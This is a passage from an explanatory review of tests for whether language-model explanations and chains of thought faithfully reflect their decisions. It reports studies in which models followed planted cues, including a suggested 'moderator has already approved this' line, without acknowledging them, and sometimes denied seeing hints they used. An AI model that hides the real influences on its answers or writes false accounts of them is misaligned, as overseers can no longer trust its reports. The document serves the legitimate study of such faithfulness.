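These results depend on GPT-4o changing one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues found that its rewrites were generally good but sometimes contained errors, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, removing a patient's mental state from the text may also remove evidence about the diagnosis.

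### Planting a cue

Testers can also add a cue that points to a particular answer but is irrelevant to the question. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe the test, a chain of thought is unfaithful if the cue changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues suggested an answer in the prompt or made (A) the right answer to every worked example. These cues systematically influenced the models, but the chains of thought didn't mention the cues. A moderation model could be tested the same way with a post that contains the line "a moderator has already approved this".

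Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that when a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Earlier models may have done worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models.

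Young then tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six types of cue as Chen and colleagues. The cues changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the cue was a suggested answer, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

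These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a cue. Three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For suggested answers, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, barely better than chance. Disagreement between methods can't explain the large gap between the weakest and strongest models, but it does make small differences between models hard to interpret.

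In a keyword search, about 87.5% of chains of thought also acknowledged the cue, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence but systematically suppress it in their answers. However, the final answers may mention the cue less often because they are shorter, and a keyword can appear without an admission that the cue mattered. An operator who keeps only a moderation model's short justification could still lose most of the evidence of such an influence.

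Planted cues are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer with different reasoning. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Letting the model make the change

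In all these tests, the tester chooses the change. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked the model to choose it, which makes the explanation a prediction about the model's own behaviour. They tested three forms:

- The model edits the text to obtain a different label, and the label should then change as requested.
- The model lists the words it needed, a program blanks them out, and the model should then answer "unknown".
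- The model blanks out the important words itself, and should again answer "unknown".

The model has to classify the changed text in a new session. Otherwise, it might give the expected label only because the request is still in the conversation.

No form of explanation was faithful for every model and task. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful form for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blanking out for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edits passed consistently only on film reviews, and its word lists only on two of the other three tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference. Madsen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are not trustworthy in general, but note that a failure might only mean that the model needed a different prompt.

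Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model could blank out the whole text, which would make it impossible to classify but wouldn't show which words mattered. An edit can also change the label while misleading the reader about why. If someone changes "The acting is bad" to "The acting is superb", the second invented classifier's score rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and the label becomes positive. Removing "bad" accounts for the whole change, because "superb" has no weight, but a reader might credit "superb".

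Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore asked whether models could find the smallest edit that works. They turned rows of simple tables into sentences about people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could have a model classify every possible combination and find the closest one with the other label. They then calculated

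excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the closest case with the other label,

on a scale where 1 is the whole width of the dataset.

When OpenAI's o3 was asked for any edit that would change its answer, all its edits worked, but they overshot by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of cases, o3 made a house count as expensive by giving it the maximum area and the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. The equivalent for text would be explaining why a review was classified as negative by rewriting it as a rave. When o3 was asked for the smallest edit, only about 40% of its edits changed the answer, but those overshot by just 0.01 or 0.02.

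The other six models showed the same trade-off. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36% when Mayne and colleagues asked for minimal edits. No model found the closest case more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Inconsistent classification doesn't seem to be the cause, since 91.4% of one Llama model's failed edits still failed when the researchers reworded the task in 50 ways. The tests relied on an exact measure of distance, which doesn't exist for ordinary text, so the size of the problem for text classifiers is unknown.

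### Whether consistent outputs amount to faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these tests examines how a model reaches its label. The tests only compare the model's outputs with each other, so, like CC-SHAP, they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could use one internal process to choose the label and another to write the explanation, and still produce outputs that agree. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

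Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention reveals something about the reasoning process. If inserting "joyous" changes the probabilities, the model's decision depends on that word in that text, and a test can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One method was meant to use a model's internal states to detect untrue answers that contradict knowledge encoded in the model, but in many cases it picked up unrelated features.

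The reply seems right about failures, because Qwen's explanation left out a word that changed its label, whatever happens inside the model. The objection is stronger when a model passes the test. An explanation may mention "joyous" because the word is unusual, or because a person would have mentioned it, even if the process that wrote the explanation had no access to the decision. Correlating mentions with effects makes the first possibility less likely, but it can't rule out the second if the same words matter to people and affect the model's label.

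### Incomplete and false explanations

A model may also fail these tests because its explanation is short and leaves out something that influenced the label. Such an explanation is incomplete, but what it does say is true. A false explanation names an influence that didn't exist or denies one that did. For the first invented classifier, "The review is positive because it calls the acting superb" is incomplete, since "superb" added a little to the score, while "The word 'grandmother' made no difference" is false because that word influenced the label.

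Planted-cue tests don't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A chain of thought that leaves out the cue fails the test, whether or not the reasons it gives are genuine. Some failures clearly involve falsehood. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint in their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many other explanations counted as failures are only incomplete, since any readable account of a large network must leave things out. They added three kinds of cue to the input: a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor, a tag containing the answer, and black squares marking the answer. When three small models followed a cue, at least 80% of their chains of thought did not mention it.

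They then sampled 128 responses to each question to see whether the cue would turn up if the model had more chances to mention it. If n of the responses follow the cue and c of those mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's suggestion, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the tag and the black squares, extra samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness.

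But the measure rises with k whenever a model mentions the cue at all. If 16 of 128 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@16 is about 0.90, even if each mention is pure chance. The results for the other cues could be flat because the models almost never mentioned them. The experiment shows that some models can state the cue's influence, but it doesn't show that the responses that left it out were otherwise true. Users also normally read only one explanation.

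Their second experiment tests whether a chain of thought that omits the cue still affects the answer. Let x be the original question and x_h the question with the cue, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought that the model writes for them. If p is the probability of the answer the cue suggests, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is the change in probability when the model is given the original question together with the chain of thought it wrote under the cue's influence. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. For the professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The chain of thought therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

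This is better evidence, but it shows that the text influenced the answer, not that the text was true. If a model makes up an argument for the professor's answer and that argument then leads it to give that answer, the indirect effect will be large. Siegel and colleagues argue in an appendix that researchers should separately measure whether a decision depends on the reasoning text and whether that text describes the factors behind the decision.

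Brevity also doesn't explain some of the omissions well. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it. In the "greyish" example, Qwen described the sweeping as inconclusive before the insertion but treated it as decisive afterwards. The later explanation did more than leave something out, because it gave a reason that had not been enough to produce the label before the insertion.

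Barez, Wu and colleagues are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), but their practical advice is similar. They consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but ask researchers not to treat them as sufficient explanations without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful either, and they recommend using several tests together. Their paper *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) presents work on comparing such tests, which they call causal diagnosticity.

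How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A moderator doesn't need a list of every word that slightly affected a label, but a job applicant who is told every reason except her gender has been misled, even if each stated reason played some part. A tester could distinguish brevity from falsehood by asking the model directly whether a particular factor affected its answer, since a wrong "no" can't be excused as a summary. The tester would also have to ask about factors that had no effect, because otherwise a model that always answered "yes" would pass.

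## Tests that use the explanation to predict the classifier

Someone who knows why a classifier chose a label should find its behaviour easier to predict. A simulatability test measures how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or a language model, predict the classifier's output. The students who predicted a model's outputs from rules and LIME scores took this kind of test. Simulatability tests also suit explanations written as free text, because the observer interprets them and nobody has to extract words to delete or concepts to erase.

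### Gain and label leakage

The observer predicts each label twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The target is the label the classifier chose, even if that label is wrong. The score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction matters because most people can guess how a sentiment classifier will label a film review without an explanation. If an observer predicts 70 of 100 labels correctly from the reviews alone and 93 with the explanations, the gain is 0.23.

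Label leakage, in which the explanation reveals the classifier's label, can inflate this figure. Anyone who reads "The review is positive because it calls the acting superb" will correctly predict "positive", even though the first invented classifier relied mostly on the word "grandmother".

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They don't think that leakage makes an explanation bad, but they wanted a score that a system couldn't raise just by leaking more often. Their observer is a T5-Base model, which they train to predict the classifier's labels while randomly hiding either the text or the explanation. The score then takes three steps:

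1. Call an explanation "leaking" if the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, without the text.
2. Calculate the average gain separately for leaking explanations (LAS₁) and non-leaking ones (LAS₀).
3. Take the plain average of the two: LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 explanations above leak the label:

| Explanations | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
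|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | 0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 13 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 93 | 0.23 |

The adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125, little more than half the raw gain. The explanations that don't give the label away make the observer slightly worse at predicting the classifier. The raw gain doesn't show this because there are so few such explanations.

Hase and colleagues applied the score to human explanations and to four systems built on T5. The adjusted scores are in percentage points:

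| Source of the explanations | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: adjusted score | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 14.7 | 98% | 4.3 |
| Generator explains every possible label, then a classifier chooses | 89% | 10.3 | 100% | 6.7 |
| Generator explains without a label, then a classifier chooses | 82% | 3.8 | 94% | 0.6 |
| One model for both tasks, explanation depends on the label | 92% | −1.3 | 100% | 4.3 |
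| One model for both tasks, explanation doesn't depend on the label | 81% | −7.1 | 94% | −15.8 |

On e-SNLI, an observer can predict the classifier's output correctly 94% of the time using explanations whose adjusted score is strongly negative. The score was negative mainly because explanations that didn't give away the classifier's output misled the observer. BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording, didn't correlate with the adjusted score.

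The adjustment can let a few odd cases decide the result. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking one counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The T5 observer also misses some leaks. When the researchers took its place on 600 examples, they could infer the label from 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as non-leaking. Their gains from the explanations on individual examples correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29).

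The score also doesn't remove the benefit of leakage. If someone replaced the 80 leaking explanations in the example with the bare label, the observer would still get all 80 right, and the adjusted score would still be 0.125. Grouping the explanations limits how much leakage can add to the score, but it doesn't separate reasons that imply the label from sentences that merely state it.

Readers seem to prefer explanations that leak the label. In 902 ratings by crowdworkers, explanations scored higher if the observer could infer the label from the explanation alone, but the ratings had no clear relation to how much the explanations improved the observer's predictions.

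### Predicting the answers to new inputs

An explanation that states the original label helps the observer less if they have to predict the label of a different text. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to build a test called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the test checks whether it does.

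A language model first writes new questions that the explanation should help to answer. Human annotators then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and the testers discard the questions for which it doesn't. This leaves a set C* of questions, from which they calculate two scores:

precision = (questions in C* where the expected answer matches the model's answer) / (all questions in C*)

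generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of questions in C*).

One of the similarity measures ignores very common words and divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two questions.

The second invented classifier gives the score 0.5, minus 1 for "thin", minus 2 for "bad" and plus 3 for "not" and "bad" together. The table shows what a reader could expect from each of the two explanations of its decision on the film review:

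| New review | Classifier's label | Expected from "'not bad' outweighs 'thin'" | Expected from "The reviewer praises the acting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is thin but the songs are not bad | positive | positive | – |
| The songs are not bad | positive | positive | – |
| The acting is wonderful | positive | – | positive |
| The acting is wonderful but the plot is thin | negative | – | positive |
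| The acting is wonderful but the songs are bad | negative | – | positive |

The explanation about "not bad" has a precision of 2/2, and the one about the acting has a precision of 1/3. Their generality scores are 0.50 and 0.56, if "not" counts as a very common word. The less precise explanation is slightly more general, so a tester needs both scores.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA) and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. Annotators predicted the models' answers on StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted their choices between replies.

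| Explanation | GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | GPT-4, StrategyQA | GPT-3.5, choice of reply | GPT-4, choice of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought before the answer | 77.3% | 81.1% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Explanation after the answer | 76.8% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it led readers to expect GPT-4 to say yes.

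Precision had almost no relation to plausibility. For each question, annotators rated the plausibility of four explanations, and the average correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.012 (0.021 for rank correlation). Annotators' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so Chen and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters can't explain the result. However, the precision of a single explanation is a rough estimate, since on StrategyQA it is based on about six usable questions. This imprecision would weaken any real correlation, though probably not to zero.

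These precision figures have no baseline. A coin toss would match half the answers to yes-or-no questions, and an annotator who knew the facts would match more without reading any explanation. The explanations influenced the predictions, because precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. But that result doesn't show how much the normal explanations added to what the annotators already knew.

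The test suits classifiers because their outputs come from a short list. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of the difficulty with text generation. A reader given the explanation "the summary should include the key event" can predict that a summary of an article on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the wording.

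### A positive result for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models have since been replaced, but they are much closer to current ones than GPT-4 is. The researchers turned rows from seven tables into short descriptions, such as of a patient or an employee, and asked each model for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. The new inputs mostly came from the same tables and differed from the original in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs of original and new inputs. Five language models, including four of the 18 tested, acted as observers.

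They divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

With the explanations, the observers' accuracy for GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about 35% of their errors. This share, the normalised gain, was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose with size among the Qwen models, but not among the commercial ones.

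The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On these dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations made predictions much worse (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

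For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label may overstate the harm, because their definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before reading them.

Descriptions generated from tables are also simpler than most texts that classifiers label. In a smaller trial on written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9.4% for a Qwen model and 2.9% for a Gemma model, compared with about 35% for the same models in the main experiment.

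### People gain less than language models

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) repeated the test on StrategyQA with both human and language-model observers. The explained answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, none of which were current models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker language-model observer and about 0.15 for a stronger one.

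The study's 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers with an accuracy of 0.614 before reading explanations and 0.634 after. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant correctly predicted an answer about police officers, then changed the prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

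The language-model observer agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. A gain measured with language models is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person. The gain also depends on how the tester writes the new questions. Without explanations, people predicted correctly 82% of the time when the question changed a word like "all" to "some", and 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption.

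### What the observer already knows

An explanation can help an observer by supplying facts about the task instead of facts about the model. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
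| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

About nine-tenths of the benefit remained even though the other model had no access to the decision, so most of the gain must come from something other than self-knowledge. Part of it comes from observers making fewer false predictions that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one.

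Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of two to four percentage points to privileged self-knowledge. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 explained its prediction mainly by the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, junior position, age and education. For a new input in which the employee had more education and had worked at the company longer, all five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

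The advantage is real, but a model could have it without any access to its own decision. If training has taught GPT-5.2 to associate short service with leaving, that association could shape its answer and, separately, the reason it writes when asked. Claude's text would reflect different associations, so it would fit GPT-5.2's answers less well.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in question answering. They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage, with GPT-5 mini as the observer. The gains are in percentage points of exactly matching answers:

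| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Template that quotes the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template that names the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attribution scores reworded into fluent prose were much less useful than a stiff template that quoted a whole sentence. Chains of thought did best. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

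Leakage can also occur in this design. In one example, the chain of thought notes that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asks when that office was founded. From this, the observer can tell almost directly that the model will give no answer.

Explanations also help less when the observer can already predict the classifier well. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the weakest observer's accuracy from 65% to 77% and the strongest observer's from 79% to 84%. The strongest observer had less room to improve, but it also corrected a smaller share of its errors, about 23% compared with 34% for the weakest. The same explanations may therefore appear less informative as observers improve.

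### Behaviour that common sense doesn't predict

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviour that is harder to guess. Their program searches a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

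The observer reads the conversation and judges whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because the program had selected them for testing.

Self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the positive one because they studied odd behaviour on open-ended prompts rather than decisions about tabular data. This fits the evidence that task knowledge produces most of the gain. A sensible account of heart disease helps an observer predict a model that diagnoses sensibly, but not one misled by a parameter's name. If the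 same holds for text classifiers, self-explanations will be least informative about strange errors, which developers most need to understand.

Methods that read a model's internal states did no better. One of them describes hidden states in ordinary language. Its descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

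### Predicting a decision without describing it

Simulatability tests measure something users need, since a moderator or a job applicant often wants to know what would change the outcome. But an observer can predict every label from an explanation that misdescribes the process. Suppose the second invented classifier is explained this way: "It checks whether 'bad' appears without 'not', then whether 'thin' appears without both 'not' and 'bad', and rejects the review if either is true." An observer could use this to predict all the labels correctly, but the classifier adds up numbers and makes no such checks. The explanation is enough for someone who only wants to predict the next label, but a developer who wants to adjust the weights would look for rules that don't exist.

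A false explanation can also do well if the test inputs are too ordinary to include cases where it fails. Suppose most reviews that mention a grandmother describe a family outing. The explanation "The review is positive because it describes a family outing" would then predict the first invented classifier's labels well on real reviews. To expose the error, the tester would need reviews of family outings that don't mention a grandmother. Deliberate edits are more likely than real data to supply such reviews, but they can produce unnatural text.

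Researchers disagree on how much to conclude from a gain in prediction. Mayne and colleagues treat their gain as a measure of faithfulness and call a score of 1 "perfectly faithful". Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve prediction without faithfully describing the model's internal process. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. The last two positions claim less and are easier to defend, because none of these experiments compares the explanation with the model's internal computation.

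A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the model's answers. The score may also be low because the model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall.

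## Whether the tests agree, and what training against them achieves

No record exists of the reasons behind a large network's label, so researchers can't check a faithfulness test against known answers, as they can a spam filter. If an explanation passes the insertion test but gets a low CC-SHAP score, it isn't clear which result to believe. Researchers have worked around this by building models whose reasons they partly know, by comparing tests with each other, and by training a model to do well on one test and then measuring it on the others.

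### Editing a model to create an answer key

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit the facts stored in a model so they can say in advance which of two explanations is faithful. In one example, the question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" They edit one copy of the model so that she is a researcher and another so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that she is a researcher should therefore be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

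A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give the researcher explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

D = (1/n) Σ 1[ F(eᵢ, M) > F(e′ᵢ, M) ]

Here F is the metric, M is the edited model, eᵢ is the explanation that matches M's edit, e′ᵢ is the one that matches the other copy's edit, and n is the number of pairs. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The score expected by chance is 0.5.

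In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited models by adding a new fact to the prompt. The tasks were checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting the objects in a category, and answering questions that require several facts. They mostly used explanations constructed to fit the edits, because the edited models' own explanations often didn't mention the new fact.

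They graded the insertion test, simulatability and CC-SHAP, along with four tests from 2023 by Lanham and colleagues that tamper with a chain of thought:

- Early answering cuts the text short and asks for the answer.
- Filler tokens replaces the text with a row of dots.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model continue.

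If the model depends on what it wrote, the first three changes should affect the answer and the paraphrase should not. In each cell below, the first score is for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and the second is for Gemma 2 with 9 billion:

| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
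| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
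| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Insertion test | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Paraphrasing did best overall, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cells, but never by much and significantly so in only five. Filler tokens identified the faithful explanation on facts 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so a developer could not assume that a test that works on one model will work on another. No metric clearly beat chance on questions that require several facts. Larger Qwen models didn't give consistently better results.

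The scores near zero at the bottom of the table are misleading because the formula counts ties as failures. These two metrics produce coarse scores, so both explanations in a pair often get the same one. Suppose a metric ties on 90% of pairs, ranks the faithful explanation higher on 7% and ranks it lower on 3%. Its diagnosticity is 0.07, even though it ranks 70% of the untied pairs correctly. With half credit for ties, it would score 0.52. The insertion test was very unlikely to separate the pairs, since an explanation constructed in advance would rarely mention a randomly inserted word.

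When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no versions of the four chain-of-thought tests with versions that measure changes in probability, every score rose. The score for the filler-tokens test rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on facts with Qwen. They conclude that graded metrics are better at recognising faithful explanations. That may be true, but ties probably account for much of the increase here too, since a yes-or-no metric decided by a coin toss for each explanation would score only 0.25 under this formula.

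The answer key can also be wrong. If an edit has worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. This held for nearly all pairs on facts but for fewer than half on analogies, probably because the analogy prompt contradicted well-known facts about capitals. CC-SHAP's scores on analogies, 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, are therefore weak evidence about CC-SHAP. The planted pairs are also simpler than most real cases. In the Rihanna example, one explanation states something that the edited model treats as false. But a sentence such as "The review is positive because it calls the acting superb" can be unfaithful even when it is true of the review.

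### Models trained to have known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created an answer key with numbers in it. They invented 100 choosers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each chooser picks the option with the higher total

ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅,

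where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute. This is the same kind of sum as in the first invented classifier.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both since replaced by newer models, on 50 choices by each chooser. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data. From new choices, they then estimated the weights that the models had actually learned, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report only how heavily each attribute counted. The results are correlations between the reported weights and the ones in use, so they aren't accuracy rates:

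| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used correct reports for half of the choosers, and the test used the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

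The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or worked them out from their earlier choices, because every report came from a new session. This result is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the simulatability tests, in which self-explanations had a small advantage over another model's explanations. But it doesn't show how the models reported the weights. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way, without any inspection of its own workings.

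Training on correct reports also helped with preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new choosers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense can help with these, since the models' existing assumptions about which cereal someone would like aren't random. All the experiments also gave the models the five attributes to rate, and a developer who doesn't suspect that "grandmother" matters wouldn't list it.

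### Two tests of the same explanations

Without an answer key, researchers can at least check whether two tests give the same verdict. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two to explanations that they wanted to use as worked examples in prompts. The first is an average of three scores:

- whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it
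- whether the prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support another label
- whether the model notices that information is missing once the important words are gone

The second test, adapted from Madsen and colleagues' work on self-explanations, uses only a rewritten explanation. The model edits its explanation as little as possible so that it supports another label, and then answers the question again with the edited version in the prompt. If the answer changes to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

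Across four models and six benchmarks, the two tests gave opposite verdicts on about half of the explanations. That sounds alarming, but part of it comes from where the researchers drew the line. They counted only the top quarter of explanations on the average score as faithful. If the rewriting test passes a share p of the explanations and the two tests are unrelated, they will disagree on

0.25 · (1 − p) + 0.75 · p = 0.25 + 0.5p

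of them, which is half if p is 0.5. If p is 0.75, the tests have to disagree on at least half of the explanations, even if they rank them identically. The disagreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the two tests measure different things.

The effect on the choice of examples is easier to interpret. Dhaini and colleagues put six worked examples into each prompt and compared random examples with those whose explanations scored highest or lowest. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The first figure in each cell is for the explanations rated most faithful and the second is for those rated least faithful:

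| Task | Average of three scores | Rewriting test |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | +1.2 / −15.5 | +2.2 / +4.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | +0.2 / +2.4 | +0.5 / −3.6 |
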